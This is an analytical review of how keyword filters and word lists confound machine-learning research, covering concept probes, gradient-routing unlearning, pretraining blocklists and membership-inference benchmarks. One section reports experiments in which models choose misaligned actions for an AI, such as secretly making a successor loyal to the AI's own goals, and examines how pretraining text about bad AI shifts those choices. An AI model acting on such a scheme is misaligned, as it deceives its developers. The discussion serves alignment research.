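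*Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that compares a user's posts with 24 template sentences and takes only the 16 closest matches as input. One template is "I am diagnosed with depression", almost the same phrase that had put users in the depressed group, so the detector could easily benefit from posts that repeat that phrase. It reached an F1 of 70.3, compared with 62.5 when the same model was given posts chosen by a clustering method.

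Repeated disclosures may account for some of this improvement, but 21 of the templates describe symptoms, such as "I always cry", and could help for legitimate reasons. A repeated disclosure is useful evidence if the aim is to find everyone who has depression, but much less useful for early detection, since a person who writes about a diagnosis already has one.

### Example pairs that name the concept

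Researchers who create their own examples can remove the obvious words before training. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts. GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs with similar sentence structures, one with the concept and one without. For example, one ambition text is "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and in the paired text the speaker needs the followers to see something.

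Abdelwahab and colleagues dropped any pair in which either text named the concept or a close synonym. They searched for word stems, such as "ambit" and "aspir" for ambition, and "env" and "jealous" for envy. The paper doesn't explain how the program matched these stems, but it probably looked for the letters either at the start of a word or anywhere in it, because a standard stemming program shortens "envy" to "envi", not "env". Matching "env" at the start of a word would also catch "environment", "envelope" and "envision", and matching it anywhere would catch "Denver" as well.

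The mistake would do little damage here. A match removes both texts in a pair, so the remaining examples with and without envy still cover similar subjects. The envy dataset was also the largest of the four, with 15,350 examples. The same stem would do more damage in a filter that chooses a trusted set, because it would move texts about the environment to the untrusted side and give a detector an irrelevant topic to learn. Cohan and colleagues avoided a similar problem with "add", which is both an abbreviation for attention deficit disorder and a common verb. They removed posts containing it but did not exclude control users for using it.

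The examples were still easy to separate by vocabulary after the named concepts were removed. In a language model's embedding layer, each token has the same vector whatever its context, so an average of these vectors works much like a word count. A probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy in Llama 3 8B. Probes on the last token in the middle and final layers, where the model has processed the whole text, reached 91–92%.

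The remaining cues are easy to find in the published examples. Two of the texts about democracy mention "civic engagement", which a search for "democra" would miss. Whether such words are a confound depends on the purpose of the probe. "Aim to" is a reasonable sign of ambition, but a probe that has learned a few phrases GPT-4o uses often may fail on texts by other writers.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on randomised labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This shows that the original labels are related to something in the text, but accuracy would fall in the same way if they were related only to a few telltale words.

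They then tested the probes on stories of 32 sentences in which only two sentences express the concept. A probe on the last token responded to those sentences, while a probe on the average of all the vectors so far did not. They take this as evidence that the model represents more about a concept than a word count would capture. But averaging over a whole story dilutes the signal from any two sentences, even if their vocabulary is obvious. A fairer comparison would count words in each sentence separately, which might well have detected the two sentences.

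## Children's stories divided by the words "forest" and "tree"

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) deleted part of a language model, hoping to remove a whole topic using only a few listed words. Their main test used 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. A story went into the "forget set" if it contained "forest", "tree" or "woodland", singular or plural, and into the "retain set" otherwise. The forget set made up 20% of the data. They aimed to train a model that predicts retain stories well and forget stories badly, and that cannot easily relearn what it has lost.

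The obvious way to get such a model is to train it only on the retain set. Cloud and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it works only if someone has found every story that should be removed. They wanted a method that still works when some of those stories are unlabeled.

### Confining a topic to part of the model

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to better predict the next token, and gradient routing controls which parameters adjust in response to which text. Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers of a small model. When the model trained on certain tokens in a forget story, the new neurons learned as usual, while the original neurons in those layers learned more slowly or even in reverse. After training, the researchers deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on 64 retain stories to repair the damage. Deleting the extra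 neurons had almost no effect on a control model trained without routing.

The strength of the routing depended on how much more common a token was in the forget set. The last column of the table, calculated from the weights in the paper, gives the learning rate in the original neurons as a share of the normal rate.

| Token | Forget set, per 10,000 tokens | Retain set, per 10,000 tokens | Learning rate, original neurons |
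| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | −75% |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 27% |
| bear | 10.9 | 3.8 | 68% |
| animals | 10.2 | 3.9 | 74% |
| toys | 4.3 | 11.2 | 100% |
| room | 1.8 | 8.2 | 100% |

A negative rate means that training makes the original neurons worse at predicting "tree".

Filtering on just three nouns also splits the stories by topic. "Bird" is nearly four times as common in the forget set as in the retain set, and "room" is more than four times as common in the retain set, so the filter has roughly separated outdoor stories from indoor ones. This would confound a test of a detector, but gradient routing benefits from it, because partly routing "bird" helps move the topic into the new neurons along with the word "tree".

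### What counts as a forest story

The same word list also labels the validation stories used to measure success. Cloud and colleagues write that validation data is always labelled correctly, but "correctly" here means only that the label matches the list. "Woods" is not on the list, so a story about a child lost in the woods counts as one to retain if it uses none of the listed words. The filter also catches stories that have little to do with forests. In one of the paper's sample stories, written by a model trained on all the data, a girl finds a treasure chest. The story's only tree is one with a cat stuck in it, but the filter would still put the story in the forget set.

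The result therefore applies only to stories that contain the listed words and does not show how well the model predicts other stories about forests. If gradient routing removed the whole topic, the model would also get worse at forest stories without those words, and the evaluation would count this as damage to the retain set. Labelling some validation stories by setting, and scoring the forest stories without listed words separately, would show whether this happened.

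The sample stories hint that gradient routing removed the word "tree" more completely than the topic of trees. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained only on retain stories treats the tree as a character named Bob, while the gradient-routed model's garbled text still mentions squirrels, a branch and birds. Given an opening about a kind girl, the gradient-routed model writes that she and an old lady found a boy's toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing noun is presumably "tree".

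A few samples are weak evidence, and one of Cloud and colleagues' measurements suggests the opposite. They compared the routed model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text, with that of the model trained only on retain stories. On forget stories, the routed model had a lower loss on the routed tokens and a higher loss on other tokens, so the damage extends beyond the routed words. But the routed model is also worse at retain stories, so some of the higher loss probably reflects general damage. Cloud and colleagues describe these measurements as preliminary.

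They also removed the labels from some forget stories, which every method then treated as retain stories. Whenever any labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forget stories more than training only on the stories treated as retain stories did, and its effect was harder to undo by retraining on 64 forget stories. When no labels were missing, the effect of training only on retain stories was the hardest to undo.

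The experiment removed labels at random, so every unlabelled forget story still contained a listed word and resembled the labelled ones. A real word list misses relevant stories that contain none of its words, and this experiment provides little evidence about those.

### Leaving the listed words out of the score

In their second experiment, Cloud and colleagues tested more directly whether the effect goes beyond the listed words. They trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on educational web pages and a smaller number of biology papers. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "vaccine", "DNA" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. To see how easily the model recovered, they retrained it for 32 steps on web pages and then for 20 steps on two of the biology papers. The table shows how much the loss rose above its original level.

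| Text | Rise after deletion | Rise after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology papers | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Biology papers, 20 routed tokens not scored | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web pages | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the score reduced the rise in loss after retraining only from 0.182 to 0.171, so most of the rise did not come from the model assigning those tokens lower probability. If the routed tokens made up 2% of the papers, their average loss would have risen by about 0.72, much more than that of other tokens, but the other tokens would still account for 92% of the total rise.

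The check does not rule out an effect that depends on the listed words in other ways. It leaves out "virus" and "viruses" but still scores "viral". The routed tokens also remain in the model's input. If the deletion damaged the model's ability to process "virus", its predictions for the unlisted words that follow would also get worse.

The comparison with general text is weaker than it looks. Immediately after deletion, the loss rose more on web pages than on biology papers. The difference in favour of web pages appeared only after the model had retrained on web pages, with just two biology papers to help it recover on biology. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the difference between web pages and research papers. Papers from an unrelated field would have been a better comparison.

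The experiment also does not show that the effect is specific to virology. "DNA" and "cell" occur throughout biology, and Cloud and colleagues did not test the model separately on harmless biology.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured this side effect for a related method. They added removable components to three existing models, trained the components to hold hazardous biological knowledge, deleted them and then applied a second unlearning step. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the overall score. This implies that accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more on those subjects, compared with 1.2–2.8 points on the rest. The method spared most general knowledge but removed a lot of ordinary biology along with the hazardous material.

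### From California to Oregon

Cloud and colleagues call the spread from routed text to related text "absorption". In their clearest example, they routed a single word, "California". Whenever the model had to predict that word, they restricted learning in its middle layers to one coordinate of the vector that carries information from layer to layer. After training, they ranked tokens by how closely their output vectors aligned with that coordinate. Variants of "California" came first, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento". Changing the coordinate while the model wrote made most of its sample texts shift to the topic of California or other states.

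Cloud and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because routing creates features that are useful for more than the routed text. In their explanation, these features also contribute to predictions on related text and reduce the errors there, so the rest of the model gets less training signal to learn the same thing. A competing design, in which the removable part ran only on labelled forget stories, did not show the effect.

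The California ranking is only indirect evidence for this. Models usually give the names of American states similar vectors, so a coordinate that aligns with "California" probably aligns with "Oregon" too. That doesn't show that the model has no knowledge of Oregon elsewhere. Deleting the coordinate and measuring the loss on text about Oregon would be a stronger test.

The researchers want the effect to spread from the listed words to their topic, because it could then cover relevant text that the list misses. But they do not choose how far it spreads. The same ranking also includes "Japan", "Kenya" and "villain" further down, and a developer who wants to remove knowledge of California may well want to keep knowledge of Oregon.

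### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) describes an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking, which replaces the word list with a topic classifier. Text labelled as part of the forget set updates only the removable parameters. A sample of retain text trains the model with those parameters switched off, and all remaining text updates all parameters.

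The test used English Wikipedia, where the site's own classifier gave each article one topic. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, formed the forget set. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less training compute. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else. It is negative where a filter replaced the missing articles with more text on other subjects.

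| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Shilov and colleagues see the 38% as a sign of robustness to labelling errors, since the model forgot more biology than under either filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than under the strict one. But leaving out the biology articles caused a loss of only 7% on neighbouring subjects, so most of the 38% must come from the masking itself. Some of the lost knowledge may be biology that the model would otherwise have learned from articles on medicine, and some may be knowledge worth keeping. The test cannot separate the two, because the classifier that divided the training articles also labelled the test articles.

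The paper's name for this approach, "knowledge localization", also somewhat overstates what the main Wikipedia model does. The model's compute penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion, so it had never learned the subject well. Another version with looser masking had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, so it came much closer to storing knowledge in a removable part.

The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the biology and match the ordinary model's loss, the same number as the strictly filtered model. A finished model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

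### Random and non-random label errors

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

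Spanish text presented without a label produced much larger updates in the removable parameters than English text did, which is direct evidence for absorption. This is better evidence than the California ranking because it shows where the model would learn from unlabelled text. However, Spanish is an unusually easy case because almost every sentence identifies the language, so unlabelled Spanish looks just like labelled Spanish. A story about the woods that avoids "forest" and "tree" contains much less that would identify its topic to a model.

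In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several topics at once, giving each its own removable module. They again used children's stories, but labelled them by 48 topic categories instead of a word list, so a story's label no longer depended on whether it contained particular words. In a separate test on web pages, code and scientific papers, they removed half the labels. After module deletion, the model's loss on the topics to be forgotten matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The figure was 85% with ordinary filtering, so the filtered model had forgotten less.

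Shilov and colleagues found that loss rose across many of the tokens in biology articles, whereas Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module raised loss mainly on a sparse set of tokens specific to the module's subject. Roland and colleagues also say that no one has directly tested whether absorption explains their results with missing labels.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the new method has not been used in any Claude model, and that the experiments measure next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks. In their blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues say that label errors that are not random and independent of the data remain an open question. Word lists produce this kind of error. A simple test on the original forest stories would be to label only those that contain "tree", route them, and measure the loss on stories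 that contain "forest" but not "tree".

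## Blocklists that divide pretraining corpora

Gradient routing keeps the listed text in the training data but limits which parameters it updates. An older and simpler approach is to delete that text before training, using a word list called a blocklist. This usually removes much more than the intended topic, so it is hard to tell why the resulting model behaves differently.

### The bad-words list behind C4

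C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. It excludes every page containing even one word from a public list of "bad" words, which was originally used to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter to see what the list had removed.

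The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That is under 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages were more likely to be removed, as with any filter that a single word can trigger.

Much of the removed text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of other identity groups. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the pages checked were therefore text the list was meant to catch, but the filter also removed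 discussions of same-sex marriage.

The differences by dialect were larger. The list removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which also contributed to dialect bias in abuse classifiers. As in those studies, a model trained on tweets assigned the dialects and may have relied partly on swearing. The 42% could therefore partly reflect pages that were classified as African-American English because they contained swear words on the list.

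Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text, and expect models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about minorities. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training one model on C4 with the blocklist applied and another on C4 without it.

The same list still has uneven effects on newer text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied it to web pages from August 2024, this time removing single sentences. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The effect depends heavily on the list, since one based on Hatebase removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release the code for their filters, so outsiders cannot check them in this way.

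### Terms extracted from biology papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a blocklist to keep a model from learning potentially dangerous biology. They wanted a safeguard for models that anyone can download and modify, since further training easily undoes most safeguards added at the end of training. They drew the blocklist from 24,453 papers on topics related to biological threats, which earlier researchers had collected as a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

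O'Brien and colleagues built the list from the 15,231 papers in their training split. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and then classified each term as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, with ordinary biology papers making up the rest. This left 6,178 terms. The 40% rule is lenient because it admits terms that appear more often in ordinary biology papers than in the target papers.

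O'Brien and colleagues describe the matching rule inconsistently. The main text sets the threshold for flagging a document at "two or more" listed terms in one sentence and "more than two" in another. The appendix on the list gives no number, but another appendix twice gives it as two or more, so the threshold is probably two. The rule flagged 8.42% of documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% in the annealing data, a smaller final batch with more scientific text. Unflagged documents went through no other filter.

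The stricter filter deletes every document the blocklist flags. The weaker filter uses ModernBERT, a small language model, to score the flagged annealing documents and deletes only those that score above a threshold. This reduced the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

### False positives on the list

The classifier returned 47% of the flagged annealing documents to the training data, which suggests that nearly half were false positives. The true share is probably higher. The filter removed 4.96% of the annealing data largely because O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold, 0.0105. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed only 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents. By that standard, 78% of the flagged annealing documents and 89% of the flagged pretraining documents were false positives.

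These estimates are only as reliable as the classifier. Its training data included ordinary biology papers as a contrast, so that it could not succeed just by recognising biology. However, a keyword filter had excluded papers on the dangerous topics from this contrast set, so the set has its own term leakage.

O'Brien and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding about 53,000 web documents that the list had flagged but Llama had judged harmless. But the classifier still made some obvious mistakes, such as removing a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news report on oil prices and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and that non-technical pages about the pandemic are a common example.

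### Documents the list missed

The classifier can correct the list's false positives but not its misses, because it reviews only the documents that the list flags. O'Brien and colleagues report that the list caught 98% of relevant documents in a labelled test set, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does as well on web data.

Most of the relevant test documents were papers from the same collection as those used to build the list, or versions of them rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The instructions for the lectures and articles required the language model to keep all technical terminology, so rewriting did little to test whether the list can catch the same knowledge in plain words. The test set also included web documents, but the list had already flagged all of them, so it could not miss any.

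O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would be difficult. The unflagged part of the pretraining data contains about 375 million documents. If someone read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing relevant, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or 375,000 missed documents. Running the classifier on a much larger sample would take little computing power, since reviewing the whole pretraining set would have taken roughly 2.6% of the amount used to train the model. But the classifier was trained only on papers, rewritten papers and flagged web pages, so people would still need to check some of its decisions.

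The trained models provide indirect evidence about what the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues tested five versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on questions about the target knowledge and on four general benchmarks. The table gives average scores.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Target knowledge | General benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
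| List | List | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The target average combines two tests. In one, the model does not see the answer options together, and filtering with the list alone lowered its score to 24.4%, about chance. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably infer that the filter caught most of the relevant text, since a model can learn a fact from any document that states it, whatever the wording. The same model still scored 35.4% on the other test, which uses an ordinary multiple-choice format. Some of that score may reflect knowledge from documents the filter missed, and some may come from clues in the answer options. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original benchmark, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that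 other models could answer from the options alone.

Both tests use questions that earlier researchers based on papers in the same collection as the source of the word list. The tests therefore provide little evidence about documents on related dangers that those papers do not cover.

The classifier made the filter much more precise and barely weakened it. When the classifier returned documents to the training data, scores on the target knowledge rose by about one point at most. General scores rose by up to 2.4 points, but most of that gain came from one benchmark, and each result comes from a single training run.

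In the third row of the table, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted annealing documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, which makes it a much better control than random replacement. The model still scored about nine points lower on the target knowledge than the unfiltered model, so the drop is unlikely to come just from less science in the annealing data.

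### Removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to test whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They trained models of the same size on mostly the same web data and started their baseline from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model.

They wrote the list by hand and adjusted it using 529 labelled documents, 230 of which described misaligned AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. The list had to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Two rules decide which documents to remove:

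- Any of 221 terms is enough on its own. These include fictional AIs such as Skynet, AI companies, safety organisations and technical terms such as "LLM" and "transformer".
- Any of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", is enough if one of 336 mostly negative terms also appears anywhere in the document. These include "kills", "dangerous" and, less obviously, "goals".

The filter was broad. The first rule would remove an article about electrical transformers, and perhaps a page about a law degree, since "LLM" also stands for Master of Laws. The second would remove a cheerful report on a robot football match. Most flagged documents fell under the second rule, but the most common individual triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". Tice and colleagues deliberately accepted many false positives and say the filter is probably unsuitable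 for commercial training.

Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch the 230 documents, so catching all of them does not show that the filter misses little. They had also found most of the labelled documents by looking for science-fiction terms or on websites about AI safety, so a story about a scheming machine that uses none of the usual vocabulary would probably not have been in the sample. Even removing every such story might not be enough, because Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues found that training data that never mentions a behaviour can still induce it (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026).

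### Why filtering reduced misaligned choices

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues asked each model 4,174 questions about an AI in a difficult situation, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety.

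The filtered model chose the misaligned option 31% of the time on questions based on articles and podcasts, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. On the textbook questions, the rates were 22% and 40%, respectively. Tice and colleagues attribute the difference to the filtered model being trained on fewer accounts of AI behaving badly. They think a model told to answer as an AI imitates the AIs described in its training data.

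The filtered model had also read much less about AI of any kind. Its scores moved further from 50%, the score expected from guessing, so it did not simply fail to understand the questions. But its ignorance could still have helped, because a model that knows little about AI might treat the questions as ordinary moral dilemmas, in which honesty usually sounds like the better choice. Tice and colleagues write that the filtered model is probably unaware of many of the considerations behind deceptive behaviour. On a personality test, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. They attribute this to its poor understanding of what an "AI system" is, which would push its answers towards chance. If they are right, the filter removed knowledge as well as bad examples.

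One comparison by Tice and colleagues narrows down the possibilities. They asked both models the questions with and without the sentence "You are an AI assistant," after the models had received the same chat training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Model | Questions | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | Articles and podcasts | 34.9% | 41.0% |
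| Filtered | Articles and podcasts | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Unfiltered | Textbook | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | Textbook | 24.6% | 25.7% |

Much of the gap therefore depends on what the models associate with being an AI assistant. This counts against explanations that have nothing to do with AI, such as a general change in writing quality. But it fits both remaining explanations, because the phrase would have little effect on either a model that had read few stories about bad AI or one that barely knew what an AI assistant was.

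Repeated text is a less likely cause. To keep the corpus at 500 billion tokens, Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents with random copies of those they had kept. About 46.5 billion tokens were repeats, so the model trained on each remaining document about 1.1 times on average. After chat training, the two models averaged 0.48 and 0.49 on general benchmarks.

Part of the difference could come from the order of the answers. The unfiltered model favoured one position more strongly than the other models did, and since every question appeared in both orders, this pulls its score towards 50%. Suppose a model had the same preferences as the filtered model but chose the first option 60% of the time because it sometimes ignored the content. It would score about 35% on the article and podcast questions, accounting for four of the 14 points. To account for all 14, it would have to choose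 the first option about 86% of the time.

### Control runs for a filtered corpus

None of the 11 base models that Tice and colleagues tabulate separates the effects of removing different kinds of text. The following training runs would help separate them.

| Change to the corpus | What it would test |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the same amount of text at random, with similar lengths and sources, and repeat other documents | Repetition |
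| Remove technical text about AI but keep stories of bad AI | Less knowledge of AI |
| Remove stories of bad AI but keep other text about AI | Fewer bad examples |
| Replace stories of bad AI with similar stories in which the AI behaves normally | Bad examples, with the amount of text about AI unchanged |
| Remove the same amount of text about people who kill, deceive or manipulate | Less negative text in general |

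Replacing the stories would be the most informative, because it would change how AI behaves in the text while keeping the topic and most of the vocabulary the same. If misaligned choices fell by as much as they did with the blocklist, the original explanation would be much more convincing. If they fell only when technical text was removed, ignorance would be the better explanation.

Each run would also need repeating with a different random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Tice and colleagues trained each version once because each model cost about $35,000. Their error bars cover eight ways of presenting the questions, so they do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

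Some useful checks need no new training. For example, researchers could rewrite the questions so that a human employee, instead of an AI, faces the same choice. If the filtered model also chose the misaligned option less often for the employee, the effect would not be specific to how the model expects AI to behave.

### Adding documents instead of removing them

Tice and colleagues also trained models on unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added. Language models wrote these documents, which describe AIs in situations similar to those in the article and podcast questions. The AIs choose the aligned action in one version of the corpus and the misaligned action in the other. Because the two sets have similar topics, formats and amounts of text, comparing models trained on them comes much closer to isolating the effect of how AI behaves in the training data.

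The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last column gives results on the article and podcast questions after chat training, with a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Articles and podcasts | Textbook | After chat training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
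| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, with aligned examples | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The 42-point gap between the models given aligned and misaligned examples is strong evidence that how training text portrays AI can affect these choices, but it does not show that the blocklist worked for the same reason. Adding misaligned examples raised the rate by only six points on the article and podcast questions and had no effect on the textbook questions, where filtering had lowered the rate by 18 points. The unfiltered corpus may already have contained enough bad examples that more made little difference. But the same kind of examples had a much larger effect when added only near the end of training, raising the rate to as much as 74% on the article and podcast questions.

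After chat training, the model that had read extra misaligned examples throughout training made fewer misaligned choices than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training. If so, removing such text could be counterproductive. Once they had added aligned examples, filtering helped only slightly more, and they conclude that it was not worth the complexity and the risk of losing useful text.

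The models may also have learned from the aligned examples to recognise the right answer. In many of the published questions, the aligned option is to report something to human overseers, and a model could learn to choose that wording. The textbook questions provide some reassurance, because Tice and colleagues wrote no synthetic documents for them, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same style. Public-domain novels rewritten to include kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction may contain too little about AI behaviour per page, or that a small model may have difficulty applying what it learns from fiction to high-stakes situations.

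## Membership tests that word counts alone can pass

A blocklist determines which texts a model is trained on. Membership inference uses the trained model to decide whether a particular text was in its training data. Researchers use it to look for privacy leaks and for copyrighted books and test questions in the training data. They call the detector an attack, the texts in the training data members, and all other texts non-members.

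Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it learns from, so the simplest attack flags a text as training data if its loss is low. But a text full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Several attacks try to correct for this. The reference-based attack subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. The zlib attack divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because predictable text also tends to compress well. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a text the model wasn't trained on contains more very improbable tokens.

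Testing an attack requires known members and non-members. Ideally, developers would split the data at random before training, so the two sides differ only by chance. Few developers publish such a split, so researchers usually assemble the two sides afterwards.

### A benchmark split by date

WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. If a model was trained between those dates, its training data may include the older pages but can't include the newer ones.

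WikiMIA splits pages about events by date. The pages nearly always mention when the events happened, so their words reveal which side of the split they are on, just as they do after a keyword split. WikiMIA gave researchers their clearest test of whether a split leaks its labels, which is to try to recover the labels without the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, classified texts as members or non-members in three ways. The simplest is date detection. A program extracts every date in a text and labels the text a member if the latest date falls before a cutoff (2023 for WikiMIA). This works because people rarely mention specific future dates, but it fails on new articles that mention only old dates.

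The second baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts. With enough words, such a classifier can fit any set of labels by accident, so Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the texts and measured its accuracy on the rest.

The third test is a greedy search for rare phrases, meant to identify a few members with very few false alarms. A program lists the sequences of one to five words and calculates the share of members and of non-members that contain each one. It picks the sequence with the highest ratio of member share to non-member share, then repeats the search to build a list. Any new text that contains a listed sequence counts as a member. The result is a keyword filter learned from the labels, and Das and colleagues again tested it on texts they had held back.

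On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members, date detection 52.3%, and the bag-of-words classifier 94.7%. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently got an AUROC of 0.99 from word counts. The most predictive words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

Das and colleagues found the same problem in seven other datasets. The table compares the best published attack on each with their best blind baseline.

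| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after a cutoff | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, before and after a cutoff | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers and one later month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
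| arXiv, two consecutive months | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of these margins are under one percentage point, too small to say which method is better. Even a tie is bad for the benchmark, since the baseline never sees the model. Das and colleagues go further and say the attacks perform "worse than chance", which is a little unfair because two of their baselines learn from labelled members and non-members, while attacks such as Min-K% use no labels. However, date detection needs no training, and it also beat the best attack on WikiMIA.

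The Gutenberg books show how hard it is to repair a split afterwards. Both sides had been restricted to books published between 1850 and 1910. But the members were added to the Project Gutenberg website earlier than the non-members, and the site had since changed the text it adds to each book, including a link that once ended in ".htm" and now ends in ".html". Even without this added text, the greedy search identified 16.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Meeus and colleagues noticed that the more recently uploaded books contained fewer racial slurs.

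### A filter that separates the two sides

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoids the date problem with a benchmark called MIMIR. It uses the Pile, a public training corpus whose official test set comes from the same sources and period. However, many test texts repeat passages from the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test texts also occur in the training data. For GitHub code, the figure is 76.9%. Test texts that repeat training passages are only partly unseen, so Duan and colleagues removed those with too much overlap from the non-members.

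For a text of m words, they define the overlap as

overlap = (number of its n-word sequences that occur in the training data) / (m − n + 1),

where the denominator is the total number of n-word sequences in the text. This is a keyword filter with an enormous list, made up of every n-word sequence in the training data, and a threshold set as a share instead of a count.

The default filter keeps a non-member if at most 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data. A stricter version lowers the limit to 20% and uses seven-word sequences. A 200-word text can share a continuous passage of up to 162 words with a training document and still pass the default filter, while a shared passage of 45 words is enough to make it fail the stricter one.

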